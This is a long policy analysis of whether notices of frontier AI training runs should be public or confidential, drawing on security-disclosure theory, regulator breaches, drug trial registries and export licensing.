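*A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (Swire, 2004) tries to work out when computer security experts are right that "there is no security through obscurity" and when soldiers are right that "loose lips sink ships". It sorts disclosures into four cases, based on how much they would help attackers and how much they would help defenders.

| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
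|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain: secrecy achieves nothing | Open source: publish |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military: keep secret | Information sharing: tell defenders, if possible without telling attackers |

How much attackers gain depends largely on how often they can try. *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001), an earlier draft by Swire, uses the example of a pit covered with leaves. The first trespasser falls in, but the next one walks round it, and if the first can warn friends, the pit is useless against all of them. An army attacking a base may get only one chance, but hackers can usually attack the same software repeatedly with little effort and tell one another what they find, so hidden traps in software don't stay hidden for long.

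Publication also does more good when many other defenders could use the information to protect themselves and nobody can reach them all privately. An army gains little from it, because it knows who its defenders are and can order them to improve.

The model can't give precise answers because Swire ranks each factor high or low without giving it a number, which is why *Swire on Disclosure* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2004) called it only semi-mathematical. It is still useful for sorting the fields in Tarn's notice.

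**Start dates.** Each run starts only once, so attackers can't learn Tarn's start date by trial and error and would need a leak. CITP Blog's *Security by Obscurity*, a reply to Swire from Princeton, gives the example of a troopship whose route must stay secret because the navy has no other way to protect the ship. Tarn's dates are similar, except that Tarn has other protections, and the secret expires when the run ends. Schools, hospitals and software companies would also gain from knowing roughly when the model will be ready. On Swire's account, this is worth sharing with defenders. But nobody can brief every hospital without attackers finding out too, so the sensible compromise is to publish only the quarter and give the regulator the exact dates.

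**Location.** For a large site, secrecy has mostly failed already, because anyone can look at satellite images as often as they like. The images don't show which run is using the building. Publishing that link would help a saboteur somewhat and would help very few defenders, apart from local emergency services, whom the government could tell privately. Publishing it by mistake would also be hard to undo, because Tarn can't easily move 100,000 chips. The CITP post recommends relying on secrets that are easy to change, such as encryption keys.

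**Security measures.** Details of a company's security measures would help attackers a great deal but would also help other AI companies defend themselves, so they fall into Swire's information-sharing case. Members of the Frontier Model Forum already share such information privately, and the Forum is exploring how to share it with governments too. Secrecy will probably protect guards and building plans better than network defences, which attackers can probe from a distance. AI makes this probing easier, so companies should expect details of their networks to stay secret for less time than they used to.

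A general description of security is different, and companies already publish some. An appendix to an earlier Anthropic risk report describes how the company protects model weights and lists notable controls. Disclosure may also put pressure on a company to improve, an effect Swire's model includes. After the Financial Times story, and without needing to know how anyone would break in, the former White House official Brianna Rosen called for the industry to strengthen its defences urgently, and Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, argued that the companies should be required to do more.

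But announcing good defences may only move the attack to another target. Researchers at the University at Buffalo (2025) had nearly 1,000 people play pirates who chose between two beaches after reading an official statement about the defences. Kyle Hunt, one of the researchers, gives the example of an agency announcing new screening at certain airports. Attackers might give up, change their plan, or choose an airport without the new equipment. Similarly, if Tarn announced Level 4, its investors would be pleased, but thieves might target Elm instead.

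The evidence favours secrecy about actual weaknesses. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compared attacks on software flaws after full and limited disclosure. Full disclosure led to faster attacks on a larger share of targets. A notice listing which of Tarn's systems nobody was monitoring would come close to full disclosure, but one that gave only "Level 3" would not.

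Secrecy can also go too far. Swire argues that because government agencies don't face competition, they have strong incentives to hide more than is good for security. *Is this Paper Dangerous?* (Shapiro and Siegel, 2010) describes the claim that sharing anything useful to terrorists is dangerous as an incomplete answer. An official deciding what to publish about Tarn's run will probably get more blame for a sabotaged data centre than for a hospital that had no warning.

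### When regulators lose their files

Between 2016 and 2024, intruders got into three regulators' systems that held the kind of information a company would rather keep to itself.

The closest parallel to a file of training runs is the Chemical Security Assessment Tool. American chemical plants used it to tell the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) what dangerous chemicals they held, where they were vulnerable and how they guarded against attack. They also submitted staff names for the agency to check against terrorism records. An intruder had access to the system from 23 to 26 January 2024 through a flaw in a commercial product. CISA had issued an emergency directive about that product days earlier.

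CISA took the tool offline. The files were encrypted and CISA found no evidence that the intruder had copied anything, but it couldn't rule out that someone had seen them. In June it notified the plants, asked them to keep up their defences and advised people with accounts to change any password they had used elsewhere. Congress had let the chemical security programme expire in July 2023, so by the time of the intrusion the agency had spent six months holding sensitive files for a programme it could no longer enforce.

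Intruders stole documents from the European Medicines Agency during its review of the first Covid-19 vaccines. The agency announced the attack on 9 December 2020. Pfizer and BioNTech disclosed that the intruders had seen documents from their application, and Moderna later reported that they had seen documents from its early talks with the agency. In January 2021 some of the material, including internal emails, appeared online. The agency found that the intruders had altered some of the correspondence before publishing it, in ways that could undermine trust in vaccines. The theft did not delay the review, and the agency recommended the Pfizer vaccine on 21 December 2020.

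Someone could easily misuse Tarn's forecast in the same way by stealing the notice, changing "unlikely to reach" to "likely to reach" in the line on biological weapons, and posting it. If Tarn had published a hash of the original, it could release that line with its random number and show that the posted version was false.

In the third case, the motive was money. Companies sometimes send the Securities and Exchange Commission test versions of their filings before the real ones, and in 2016 some of these contained actual earnings results. Hackers took thousands of files from EDGAR, the Commission's filing system, and traders used them to trade shares before at least 157 earnings announcements, making more than $4 million. The Commission detected the intrusion in 2016 but learned only in August 2017 that it might have led to illegal trading. It disclosed the intrusion that September and charged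 nine defendants in January 2019. A regulator's file on training runs would attract such thieves too, since news of a very large planned run could move a chip maker's share price.

The three cases show what makes a breach more damaging, though not how often regulators are breached. All three agencies held documents for many outside companies on systems connected to the internet. A regulator of frontier AI would probably deal with no more than fifteen companies, so officials could receive the notices in person and keep them on a computer with no outside connection. They could also inspect the security plan at Tarn's offices without taking a copy. The file would be less dangerous still if they deleted the addresses and dates after the run, as European law would require when the information is no longer needed.

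Encryption may not protect data permanently. The National Security Agency warned on 2 December 2026 that recent discoveries by AI companies threaten cryptographic systems, and Faisal notes that the agency believes adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later. By then Tarn's start date would be worthless to them, but a description of how it guards its buildings might still be useful.

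### What AI companies have lost themselves

The facts Tarn would report in a notice will be in its own systems whether or not it files one. A regulator's security should therefore be judged against that of AI companies, which have a poor recent security record.

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and stole details of how its technology worked. The company told its staff but not the public, and The New York Times revealed the theft more than a year later. In September 2026 researchers from Hacktron, a small firm in India, used Anthropic's Claude to break into OpenAI, CBS News reported in *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026). They did it as part of a bug-hunting programme, according to Rao's *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (2026).

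Nobody has reported stolen weights in either case. But the 2023 hacker reached staff messages, where a company discusses when its next run will start and how large it will be. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that someone can also give away research methods in a short conversation or by leaving a screen visible. Tarn's notice would not include those methods.

Anthropic disclosed errors in its security processes in its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, and judged its standard of rigour "insufficient for more capable future models". The leading AI companies are now recruiting former intelligence staff, according to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026).

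This weakens the claim that a regulator would be the careless party, but the regulator's file would still add risk because it is a second copy of the information. Suppose there are five frontier companies, and an intruder has a 20% chance each year of stealing a given company's security plan from that company and a 5% chance of getting into the regulator's files. If these risks are independent, filing would raise Tarn's own risk from 20% to 24% (1 − 0.80 × 0.95). The chance that the intruder gets all five plans in the same year would rise proportionally much more, from about 0.03% (0.2^5) to about 5%.

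The percentages are invented, but the pattern would hold for any plausible ones. A central file slightly raises each company's risk of theft, but it greatly raises the risk that all five companies' records are stolen at once. The obvious response is to keep the five security plans out of the central file and let officials read them at the companies. Dates and FLOP totals matter less, because an intruder who got all five sets would learn a lot about the industry's plans but nothing that would help them break into a building.

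### Protecting a run that the government knows about

A government can better protect a training run it knows about. An intelligence agency that noticed foreign hackers taking an interest in a power substation in Nebraska might give it little attention. If the agency knew that the substation supplied a frontier run ending on 29 May, it would have a reason to call Tarn that day. Belfield expects prior notice to help national cyber agencies prevent spying and sabotage, including tampering with the training data.

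*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) lists other kinds of help. Agencies could share threat intelligence, have their own experts test a company's defences by trying to break in, and vet its staff. These services would matter most to a company trying to get beyond Level 3, because few private firms can judge on their own whether they could keep out a foreign intelligence service. In IFP's essay collection on AI, security researchers propose a national effort to reach Level 5.

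Tarn could ask for this help without a law requiring notice, and the largest companies already have contacts in government. A legal duty would also reach companies that don't ask. It would let officials compare all planned runs and send their limited staff where they are most needed, perhaps to a company with Level 2 security that expects its model to be very good at cyberattacks.

Mitch and colleagues think a mandatory regime would achieve more than voluntary help. Under their plan, high-risk developers would register their models, submit security plans, and undergo inspections and government break-in tests. They rate this option as the most likely to stop state attackers and the most expensive for companies. They drew on seven existing security regimes, including the chemical industry's. Their plan would give the government the same sort of file that the intruder may have read in January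 2024, so the new file would need better protection than that one had.

This benefit comes almost entirely from officials, rather than the public, knowing the location, dates and security measures. It also depends on early notice. If Tarn filed in mid-February, an agency could pass on warnings before the run began on 1 March, but vetting everyone with access and testing the defences would take months, and much of the model's value would exist by then. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal would have required Tarn to give notice by mid-October, early enough for officials to find a weakness and for Tarn to fix it before there was anything to steal.

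## What drug trial registries show about public notice

Drug companies have had to announce many of their trials publicly for about twenty years. Before testing a new drug on people in the United States, a company sends the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a confidential application with its study plan, animal data and manufacturing details. For most trials after the earliest stage, it also posts a much shorter description in a public register. Researchers have studied how well companies comply with this large-scale system of divided notice and how their rivals react.

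Drug trials usually have three phases. Phase 1 mainly checks safety in 20 to 100 people, phase 2 is the first serious test of whether the drug works, and phase 3 tests it in up to 3,000 patients. Only about 10% of the drugs that enter trials reach the market, according to *Disclosure and the Pace of Drug Development* (Cunningham, Ederer and colleagues). Companies therefore get many disappointing results, which they often have reasons not to disclose.

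### How registration became public and prior

In 1986 the researcher John Simes found that combining only the published trials of chemotherapy for ovarian cancer gave a different answer from combining the registered ones. He called for an international register of all trials, but the idea took about two decades to succeed (Fernández-González, 2023, *Registering transparency*).

A 1997 American law, the FDA Modernization Act, required companies to register trials of drugs for serious or life-threatening diseases. The National Institutes of Health built ClinicalTrials.gov for this purpose and opened it to the public on 29 February 2000. One aim was to help patients find trials they could join. Many drug trials were not registered despite the law, according to *Legislation for trial registration and data transparency*.

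Medical journals had more success. In September 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors announced that its members would not publish trials unless researchers registered them at the start, or by September 2005 for trials already under way. *The ICMJE and URM* explains that the register had to be run by a non-profit organisation and free for anyone to search. Cunningham and colleagues report that ClinicalTrials.gov received about 30 new trials a week before the policy and about 220 a week in 2006 and 2007. The editors probably succeeded because companies need journal articles to persuade doctors to prescribe their drugs.

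In 2007 Congress passed a broader law that required companies to register trials from phase 2 onwards and post a summary of the results, with fines of $10,000 a day for failing to comply. The duty to post results didn't cover drugs the FDA had never approved, and people disagreed about which other trials it covered. A rule published in 2016 and in force since January 2017 settled most of these questions, extended the duty to unapproved drugs, and made researchers post their full study plans along with the results. By May 2022 the register held more than 400,000 studies from 220 countries, according to *Update on the clinical trial landscape*.

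### Hidden results and altered aims

In June 2004 New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, sued the drug company GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) for fraud over its antidepressant Paxil. In one trial, young people taking the drug had a higher risk of suicidal behaviour than those taking a placebo. Fernández-González quotes a 1998 company memo that called it "commercially unacceptable" to admit that the trial had not shown the drug to work. A 2001 article on the trial described the drug as effective and well tolerated in adolescents. GSK later settled the case and agreed to post its trials online.

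If a company never publishes a trial, doctors don't know that anything is missing. If the trial has a public registry entry from the start, they can see that it exists and ask what happened to it. By 2004, researchers estimated that only about half of all trials had been published.

Researchers can also mislead readers by changing the aim of a trial after they have seen the data. Suppose a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of appearing to help on any one measure. A team that checks 20 unrelated measures has about a 40% chance of finding at least one apparent benefit (1 − 0.975^20), and could then write as though it had planned to focus on that measure all along. To prevent this, registries ask researchers to name the primary outcome, the main measure by which they will judge the treatment, before they have any results.

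Sponsors (the companies or institutions responsible for trials) can still edit their entries after registration. According to *Prevalence of primary outcome changes in clinical trials registered on ClinicalTrials.gov*, sponsors had changed the primary outcome in 32% of about 89,000 trials registered up to October 2012, and in 36% of the industry-funded ones. Some of these changes may only have filled in a blank or clarified the wording. But ClinicalTrials.gov keeps a log of changes, so readers can check whether a sponsor changed the primary outcome suspiciously late.

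Tarn could mislead people in much the same way. It might run thirty safety tests on its new model and report the ten most flattering results. A notice naming its evaluators and allowing six weeks for testing would not prevent this, because it wouldn't list the tests they will run. The 2016 rule for drug trials is much more exact. A company testing a cholesterol drug has to specify what it will measure, such as the percentage change in total cholesterol, and when, such as after four and six weeks. Tarn's equivalent would be to name the cyberattack test, the score that would count as crossing the danger threshold, and the test date. Readers could then compare the forecast with the result.

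### The dispute over five fields

By 2004 there were several hundred trial registers around the world, with little coordination between them. The World Health Organization (WHO) planned to link them through a single search page, and in April 2005 participants at a WHO meeting agreed on 20 items every entry should contain. The drug industry objected to publishing five of them automatically: the scientific title, the treatment, the planned number of participants, the primary outcome and the main secondary outcomes. For some trials it wanted to publish these items later, or place them in escrow, where only the WHO or journal editors could see them.

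Krleža-Jerić (2005), in *Clinical Trial Registration*, noted that ten of the 20 items described the trial itself, and that withholding the disputed five would leave only a short title, the disease, who could take part, the type of study and whether it was recruiting. In Krleža-Jerić's made-up example, a reader would know that someone was studying breast cancer but not which treatment they were testing, how many women would receive it or what would count as success. Krleža-Jerić also asked who would approve each request for secrecy and decide when it should end.

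Two GSK executives replied in a letter, *Clinical Trials Registration* (Rockhold and Krall, 2006). They argued that publishing one or more of the five items early in a drug's development could undermine the work and so harm patients. They said delays would be rare. GSK would hold back only one item, for some early exploratory trials, and only with the approval of its chief medical officer, who co-wrote the letter. They saw no need for an escrow system and suggested reviewing the practice after 12 to 18 months. They also argued that published results matter more to patients than published plans.

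On 19 May 2006, after two years of consultation with companies, patients, governments and journal editors, the WHO rejected the industry's request and allowed no delay for any of the 20 items. Fleck's *No delayed disclosure for registration of clinical trials* reports that the WHO concluded that immediate publication, before a trial recruits anyone, was the only way to ensure transparency and meet researchers' ethical duties to participants. Ida Sim, who managed the project, and her colleagues called the arguments for delay "neither convincing nor compelling". The WHO had no power to make companies register, but the journal editors had already endorsed its 20 items, so a company that wanted to publish had little choice but to comply.

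Companies mostly accepted trial registration. Bhatt (2008), in *Registration of clinical trials*, recalls that they and many researchers had feared it would stifle competition, and describes the later response as overwhelming. *Compliance of clinical trial registries with the World Health Organization minimum data*, a survey of registers, found that those run by industry filled in the disputed items more completely than the others. This suggests that the companies had overstated the harm, or that being unable to publish in journals would have hurt them more, though it doesn't prove that disclosure did them no harm. They also kept some of the secrecy they wanted, because the American law excludes phase 1 trials, when rivals are least likely to know about a new idea.

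The informative fields in a notice of a training run are the ones companies would most like to leave out. Without the compute, the data and the expected capability, Tarn's public entry would be much like the one for the made-up breast cancer trial. Readers would know that a run was happening but little about the model.

### Delayed posting in the United States and Europe

American law allows a long delay in public notice of medical device trials. A company testing a device that the FDA has not approved or cleared must register the trial, but the government normally doesn't post the entry until the FDA approves or clears the device. If that never happens, the entry can stay hidden indefinitely. Device makers had argued that their products change quickly and are easier to copy than drugs, so an early description could help a competitor more. Since 2017 companies have been able to ask for earlier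 posting, and they have a good reason to do so if they want to publish in a journal that requires public registration.

Companies can also delay reporting the results of trials of unapproved products by applying for a certificate. In September 2019, 666 trials whose results were otherwise due had one, according to DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*.

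The European Union allowed delays much more widely. When its new trial database opened in January 2022, companies could delay publishing important documents, including the study plan, for up to seven years after some early trials and five years after many later ones. The European Medicines Agency, which runs the database, decided in October 2023 to abolish most of these deferrals, and the new rules took effect in June 2024. The agency wanted patients and doctors to get the main facts sooner. The old system also burdened sponsors, who had to request deferrals and prepare redacted versions of many documents. Under the new rules, the database publishes fewer documents but releases most of them earlier, although sponsors of some early trials can still delay publication.

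The European change is a warning for anyone designing delayed notice of training runs. A rule that published three fields of Tarn's notice in February 2027 would be much more useful to a school or a hospital than one that promised the whole notice in 2032, even though the second rule would look more open. The American device rule has a different flaw, because it ties publication to approval for sale, which may never come.

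### Whether registration changed what trials found

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, report that trials began to show benefits much less often around the time registration began. They collected 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) reported a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with two of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. All of the later trials had registered before publication, and none of the earlier ones had.

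Chance alone would rarely produce such a large difference (p = 0.0005), but researchers could produce it by choosing the primary outcome after seeing the data. Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some heart-related measure other than the primary outcome. If researchers had been free to present one of those measures as the primary outcome, almost half of the later trials could have reported success, not far from the earlier rate.

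Kaplan and Irvin acknowledge that they can't show registration caused the fall. All of the trials after 2000 had registered and none of the earlier ones had, so other changes around that time could be responsible. For example, ordinary treatment for heart disease had improved, which left a new treatment less room to help. The institute also took a direct part in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas researchers had initiated most of the earlier ones. They did find evidence against some other explanations. The share of trials that compared the treatment with a placebo barely changed, from 60% before 2000 to 64% afterwards, so tougher comparisons are unlikely to explain the fall.

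The study is also limited as evidence for prior notice because researchers must have registered many of the later trials when they were well under way. By the start dates that Kaplan and Irvin list, 18 of the 25 later trials received their first funding before 2000, when ClinicalTrials.gov was not yet open. Registering before publication could still have stopped the researchers from changing the outcome at the end, but it isn't the same as publishing a plan before the work starts.

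### Whether companies complied

DeVito and colleagues measured compliance by downloading the entire American register at least 15 times a month from March 2018 to September 2019. They identified 4,209 trials with results due under the 2016 rule, which gives sponsors one year from the last measurement of the primary outcome to report. Sponsors had reported results on time for 41% of these trials, and either on time or late for 64%. The median time to report was 424 days, 59 days over the limit.

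DeVito and colleagues found that companies had roughly three times the odds of reporting on time that universities and hospitals had, after adjusting for other differences. Sponsors with many trials also did much better than those with few. The US government's own trials had the worst record, with only 31% reported on time.

Cunningham and colleagues later reported more encouraging figures for a different measure, the share of industry-sponsored phase 2 trials that reported results within two years of finishing. That share rose from 68% for trials completed in 2010–2016 to 78% for those completed in 2017–2019. It rose from 60% to 75% among unsuccessful trials and from 85% to 92% among successful ones. The rule therefore had a larger effect on unsuccessful trials, whose results companies had more reason to hide. For trials without an industry sponsor, the share rose from about 20% to about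 60%.

The threat of fines probably helped, since many reports arrived at or just after the one-year deadline. But the FDA has rarely enforced that deadline. DeVito and colleagues found no sign of enforcement by 2019, although a company a year late could in theory have owed more than $3.6 million. The FDA sent its first formal notice of non-compliance in April 2021, to the drug company Acceleron Pharma. By 2023 it had sent only a handful more and had not fined anyone.

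DeVito and colleagues could expose this without the FDA's permission or help because the trials and their dates were public. Their small team at Oxford worked out which results were late and published a ranking of sponsors, which nobody could have done with a confidential register. Missing information still limited the work slightly. ClinicalTrials.gov doesn't show whether a trial belongs to certain confidential FDA applications, so the team had to leave out trials where that fact decided whether the law applied. A public notice of Tarn's run should therefore include whatever outsiders need to work out which duties apply and when, even if it leaves out much else.

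### How rivals responded

Drug companies watch one another closely. In *Trials and Terminations*, Krieger (2021) studied what they did with their own phase 2 projects between 1997 and 2014 after a rival's project failed. A rival's failure can be good news because it removes a competitor, or bad news because the same approach may not work for anyone else. Krieger separated the two effects by comparing failures of rival drugs that shared the company's technology, its target disease, or both.

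| Rival's failed project | Effect on the rate at which companies dropped their own project |
|---|---|
| Same disease, same technology | More than doubled |
| Different disease, same technology | Rose by 18% |
| Same disease, different technology | No effect on average |

What companies learned from a rival's failure evidently mattered more to them than the benefit of having less competition. In 2018, for example, the drug company Incyte announced that its cancer drug epacodastat had failed. NewLink Genetics then stopped a melanoma trial of a similar drug and cited the failure as a reason. Bristol-Myers Squibb ended three trials of its own version, which it had acquired by buying another company for $1.25 billion. Krieger estimates that this kind of learning redirected more than $2 billion of research spending, and that without it companies would have spent about 3.7% more time running phase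 2 trials.

This shows that news of rivals' research can redirect investment, but it doesn't test registration, because companies mostly announced their failures through press releases, financial filings and lists of the drugs they were developing. A register adds the most information when a company would rather not make an announcement.

Cunningham and colleagues studied the effect of a disclosure rule more directly. After the 2016 rule took effect, the median length of industry-run phase 2 trials rose from about 700 days to about 900. The share of phase 1 trials that led to another trial of the same drug within a year fell from almost 70% to less than 50%. Among cancer trials that had been running for two years, the average number of active sites fell from about eight to fewer than four. Cunningham and colleagues think companies slowed down because they expected to learn more from rivals'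 results, and so had more to gain by waiting.

Two details support this explanation. Companies slowed down more when many trials of related drugs had finished but not yet reported, so they could expect useful results soon. Trials run by universities and other non-industry sponsors slowed little, if at all, although they also began reporting many more results. Still, the study mainly compares one period with another. Trials had already begun to slow in 2015 and 2016, after the government announced the rule but before it applied. Companies may have been preparing for the rule, or something else may have slowed them down. New international guidelines on running trials also came out around then, though Cunningham and colleagues doubt that these changed enough to matter.

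It is hard to say whether the slowdown was harmful. A company that waits and learns that a rival's similar drug has failed saves money and spares its volunteers a pointless risk. But if its own drug would have worked, patients get it later. Cunningham and colleagues use a simple model to show that full disclosure isn't always best for society, because the harm from waiting can exceed the savings.

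The main lesson for training runs is that drug companies responded to their rivals' results. According to *Information Disclosure and Peer Innovation* (2024), rivals could learn little more from the American register before 2007 than when a trial started and stopped, and the new law gave them detailed outcomes as well. Tarn's notice would be closer to the older kind of entry, because it would contain plans and a forecast but no findings. If Tarn later had to publish which training methods had failed, Alder could save a great deal of money by avoiding them, and might delay its own run until it had read the report. More disclosure seems to have slowed rivals down in the drug industry, which is the opposite of the usual fear about AI. But none of these studies isolates the effect of announcing a project before it starts, so they can't settle whether Alder would respond to Tarn's dates by racing.

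### Where the comparison with training runs holds

Drug trials and training runs are both expensive projects that a company plans in detail beforehand. In both, the company knows much more about the risks than anyone else and can profit by presenting the results selectively. The two industries have also made similar objections to publicity. Experience with trial registries is therefore fairly good evidence that a short public entry is practical, that outsiders will use it to check promises, and that an unenforced law will leave gaps.

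McKernon and colleagues note that governments already keep registries of clinical trials, among other things, and want governments to know as much about AI as they do about other powerful industries. Their proposed AI registry would show the public only whether a developer had registered its model. A clinical trial registry shows the public much more, so it is a better precedent for dividing notice between the public and regulators than for the closed system they propose.

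Several differences make public notice easier to justify for drugs.

A drug company usually applies for a patent on its compound before testing it on people. A rival who learns about the drug from a trial registry generally can't sell a copy until the patent expires. AI companies rely much more on secrecy to protect their training methods. This difference matters less if a public notice leaves those methods out, but a description of a company's training data could still give a rival a valuable idea that no patent protects.

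**Volunteers.** Trials expose people to risk, and Krleža-Jerić argues that research on humans is justified only if the public gets the knowledge it produces. Publicity also helps drug companies recruit patients. Tarn has no patients to recruit, and although its model may put many more people at risk than a trial does, those people haven't volunteered. The argument for telling them therefore has to rest on the risk they face rather than on a promise made to participants.

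Phase 2 trials last about two and a half years on average, while Tarn's pre-training lasts 90 days. A drug company that learns a rival's start date can do little about it within a few weeks, but an AI company might be able to bring forward a release. The one-year deadline for reporting trial results would also be far too long for AI, because Tarn might have replaced the model by then.

Drug registries cover thousands of trials, so researchers can measure how often sponsors hide results or change a trial's aims. Kaplan and Irvin needed 55 trials spread over several decades to find their pattern. Five companies making a few large training runs a year would produce too little data for that kind of study, so outsiders would have to examine each notice individually.

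Journal editors could enforce trial registration by refusing to publish unregistered trials, because companies cared about being published. AI companies can sell a model without publishing in a journal. The customer checks that McKernon and colleagues propose would come too late to make anyone announce a training run. A company that rents out chips could ask for proof of registration before a large run starts, but this wouldn't work for a developer like Tarn that owns its data centre.

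Someone who stole Tarn's weights would have a working model the same day, whereas someone who copies a drug trial's study plan still has to make the drug, find patients and spend years testing it. The notice wouldn't contain the weights, but its location, security and date fields could help a thief get to them. ClinicalTrials.gov lists the hospitals where trials take place, but a burglar who broke into one couldn't take enough to start a rival business. The long and mostly uneventful history of publishing trial locations therefore doesn't show that publishing Tarn's address would be safe.

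## What export licensing shows about confidential filing

The US government publishes its export licensing rules in great detail but keeps nearly every application secret, whereas anyone can look up an individual drug trial. Supporters of regulator-only notice want something close to the export licensing system for training runs.

### How a licence application works

Suppose Fir Instruments, a fictional American company, wants to sell a very fast oscilloscope to a laboratory in India. It first checks the Commerce Control List, which describes controlled goods, software and technology by their technical performance. If the sale needs a licence, Fir applies online to the Bureau of Industry and Security, naming the buyer, the final user and the companies handling the shipment, and giving the quantity, price and intended use.

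The State, Defense and Energy departments also review licence applications (S&P Global, 2026). If the departments disagree, the dispute goes up through committees of more senior officials. The bureau then refuses the application, returns it without a decision, or approves it, often with conditions. The average wait was 62 days in 2025, up from 38 in 2023, according to official figures in the US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026).

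Only the applicant learns the outcome of an export licence application. Section 1761(h) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (*§ 4820. Enforcement* in the U.S. Code) requires officials to withhold the application, the licence and the decision from the public unless the Secretary of Commerce finds that release is in the national interest. Officials therefore don't have to rely on the general exemption for commercial information.

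The reasons for the secrecy are mostly commercial. Competitors could combine even a bare list of licence holders with other information to work out who is selling what to whom. Officials have also promised applicants confidentiality, and exporters might describe their customers less frankly without it.

But other parts of the government can see the files. The Justice Department's *Disclosure of Information Collected Under the Export Administration Act* concluded that an earlier law barred release to the public but not to other federal agencies. The 2018 Act requires officials to pass on information that other agencies need for enforcement. Unless a law on training runs forbade this, officials could share Tarn's confidential notice well beyond the office that received it.

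### What the public can see

The export control list contains exact numbers, such as encryption key lengths and chip processing speeds. De Mooy (2026) points out in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that companies can use these numbers to determine their obligations while the government's methods of assessment stay classified. A FLOP threshold for training runs would work the same way.

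Companies can also use published limits to design products that fall just below them. After the United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022, Nvidia offered Chinese customers the A800, an existing chip modified to have slower connections to other chips. The A800 fell outside the limits until the bureau tightened them a year later. Outsiders could also see this gap because the rule and the chip's specifications were public.

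The bureau publishes details of individual cases when it punishes a company. In 2023, the disk-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million for selling drives to China's Huawei without the licences it needed. The public can also read the Entity List, which names foreign companies that need a licence for some or all American goods. The list needs constant updating because companies use shell firms to get round it, according to a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). S&P Global reported that the bureau added no names between October 2025 and July 2026, the longest gap since 2008. Outsiders could therefore tell, without seeing any licence file, that the bureau had stopped adding names.

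Readers can do much less with the figures on licences. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *FY 2025 Annual Report*, the Biden administration granted more than 2,100 licences for companies on the Entity List, but only 16 new ones followed in the last three quarters of 2025. That is a fall from about 44 a month to about two. The report accuses the earlier officials of "rubber-stamping" applications, but readers can't check whether the 2,100 licences covered advanced chip-making machines or low-risk goods such as office furniture. The bureau also chose which figures to release, and these make its current leaders look strict.

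The United Kingdom publishes considerably more. Every quarter it lists how many licences it granted, refused and revoked for each destination, describes the goods, and gives the value of most standard licences. It does not name the exporters. The Campaign Against Arms Trade, a pressure group, has built a searchable database from these figures and has challenged sales to Saudi Arabia in court.

In 2019 the Court of Appeal ruled that ministers had acted unlawfully because they had not assessed whether the Saudi-led coalition had already broken the laws of war in Yemen. Ministers reconsidered and resumed licensing in 2020, and a second challenge failed in 2023. The judges heard some of the evidence in closed sessions. Campaigners could see from the statistics which sales to question, but they needed a court to examine how the government had reached its decisions.

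British export licensing statistics hide exporters' identities reasonably well because the government issues thousands of licences a year. Leaving out names would protect frontier AI companies much less because there are so few of them.

### How Congress and outsiders have fared

People outside government have had little success obtaining licence files. The Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, a research group, sued the Commerce Department for licensing data and lost in the D.C. Circuit (*WI Proj Nuc Arms v. COMM*, 2003). The court relied on the "unique statutory framework" that Congress had created to keep export data confidential.

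The chair of a relevant congressional committee can demand any export licensing file, and so can the committee's senior member from the minority party. The minority member's power matters because a chair from the president's own party may prefer not to ask. Committee members can't publish what they receive in confidence unless the full committee decides that secrecy is contrary to the national interest.

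In October 2021 the House Foreign Affairs Committee released figures showing that in about six months the bureau had approved licences worth some $103 billion for suppliers to Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC. Both companies were on the Entity List. Commerce objected that such a snapshot could mislead people and politicise licensing. The figures could indeed mislead, because a licence only permits a sale and many approved sales never happen.

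In a 2023 report, the same committee complained that the bureau approved most requests to send controlled technology to Chinese companies. According to Morrison Foerster's *Export Control Transparency Act signed into law* (2025), such complaints led to the export-control transparency law that President Trump signed on 19 August 2025.

The *Maintaining American Superiority by Improving Export Control Transparency Act* (2025) requires a yearly report to one committee in each chamber of Congress. For each application, the report must list the exporter, the buyer, a description of the item, its estimated value and the decision. It must also include the results of checks on how buyers used the goods. The report covers only buyers that are both in an arms-embargoed country, such as China, and on the Entity List or a similar list of military users. Everything in it except the aggregate statistics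 is exempt from public disclosure.

The first report was due in August 2026. In Export Compliance Daily's *Lawyer* (2025), the trade lawyer Luciano Racco predicted that some exporters would become more cautious about applying, because lawmakers might investigate the companies named and the report might leak. Racco also expected slower decisions at first. Companies may therefore change their behaviour even when only a few dozen legislators can read about them.

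Exporters have doubts about the system. In the US-China Business Council's survey, only 30% of respondents thought the bureau largely followed its procedures and timelines, while 47% thought other export-control agencies did. These companies can see their own files but cannot tell whether officials treated a competitor better.

### Licences for AI chips

Licensing of AI chips became a major political dispute in 2025, and much of what the public knows about it came from the companies. On 9 April the US government told Nvidia it would need a licence to sell its H20 chip to China. Investors learned of this on 15 April, when Nvidia disclosed the requirement in a securities filing and said it expected charges of up to about $5.5 billion.

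Nvidia had received an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence for sales the published rules don't cover. The bureau has been using these letters more often, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026).

That August the Financial Times reported that Nvidia and AMD had agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for licences. Nvidia then told investors that some of its Chinese customers had received licences but that it had not shipped any H20 chips under them. In January 2026 the bureau published a rule allowing it to consider sales of the more powerful H200 case by case. The following month Nvidia disclosed that the government had approved small quantities, but that it had not yet earned any revenue from them.

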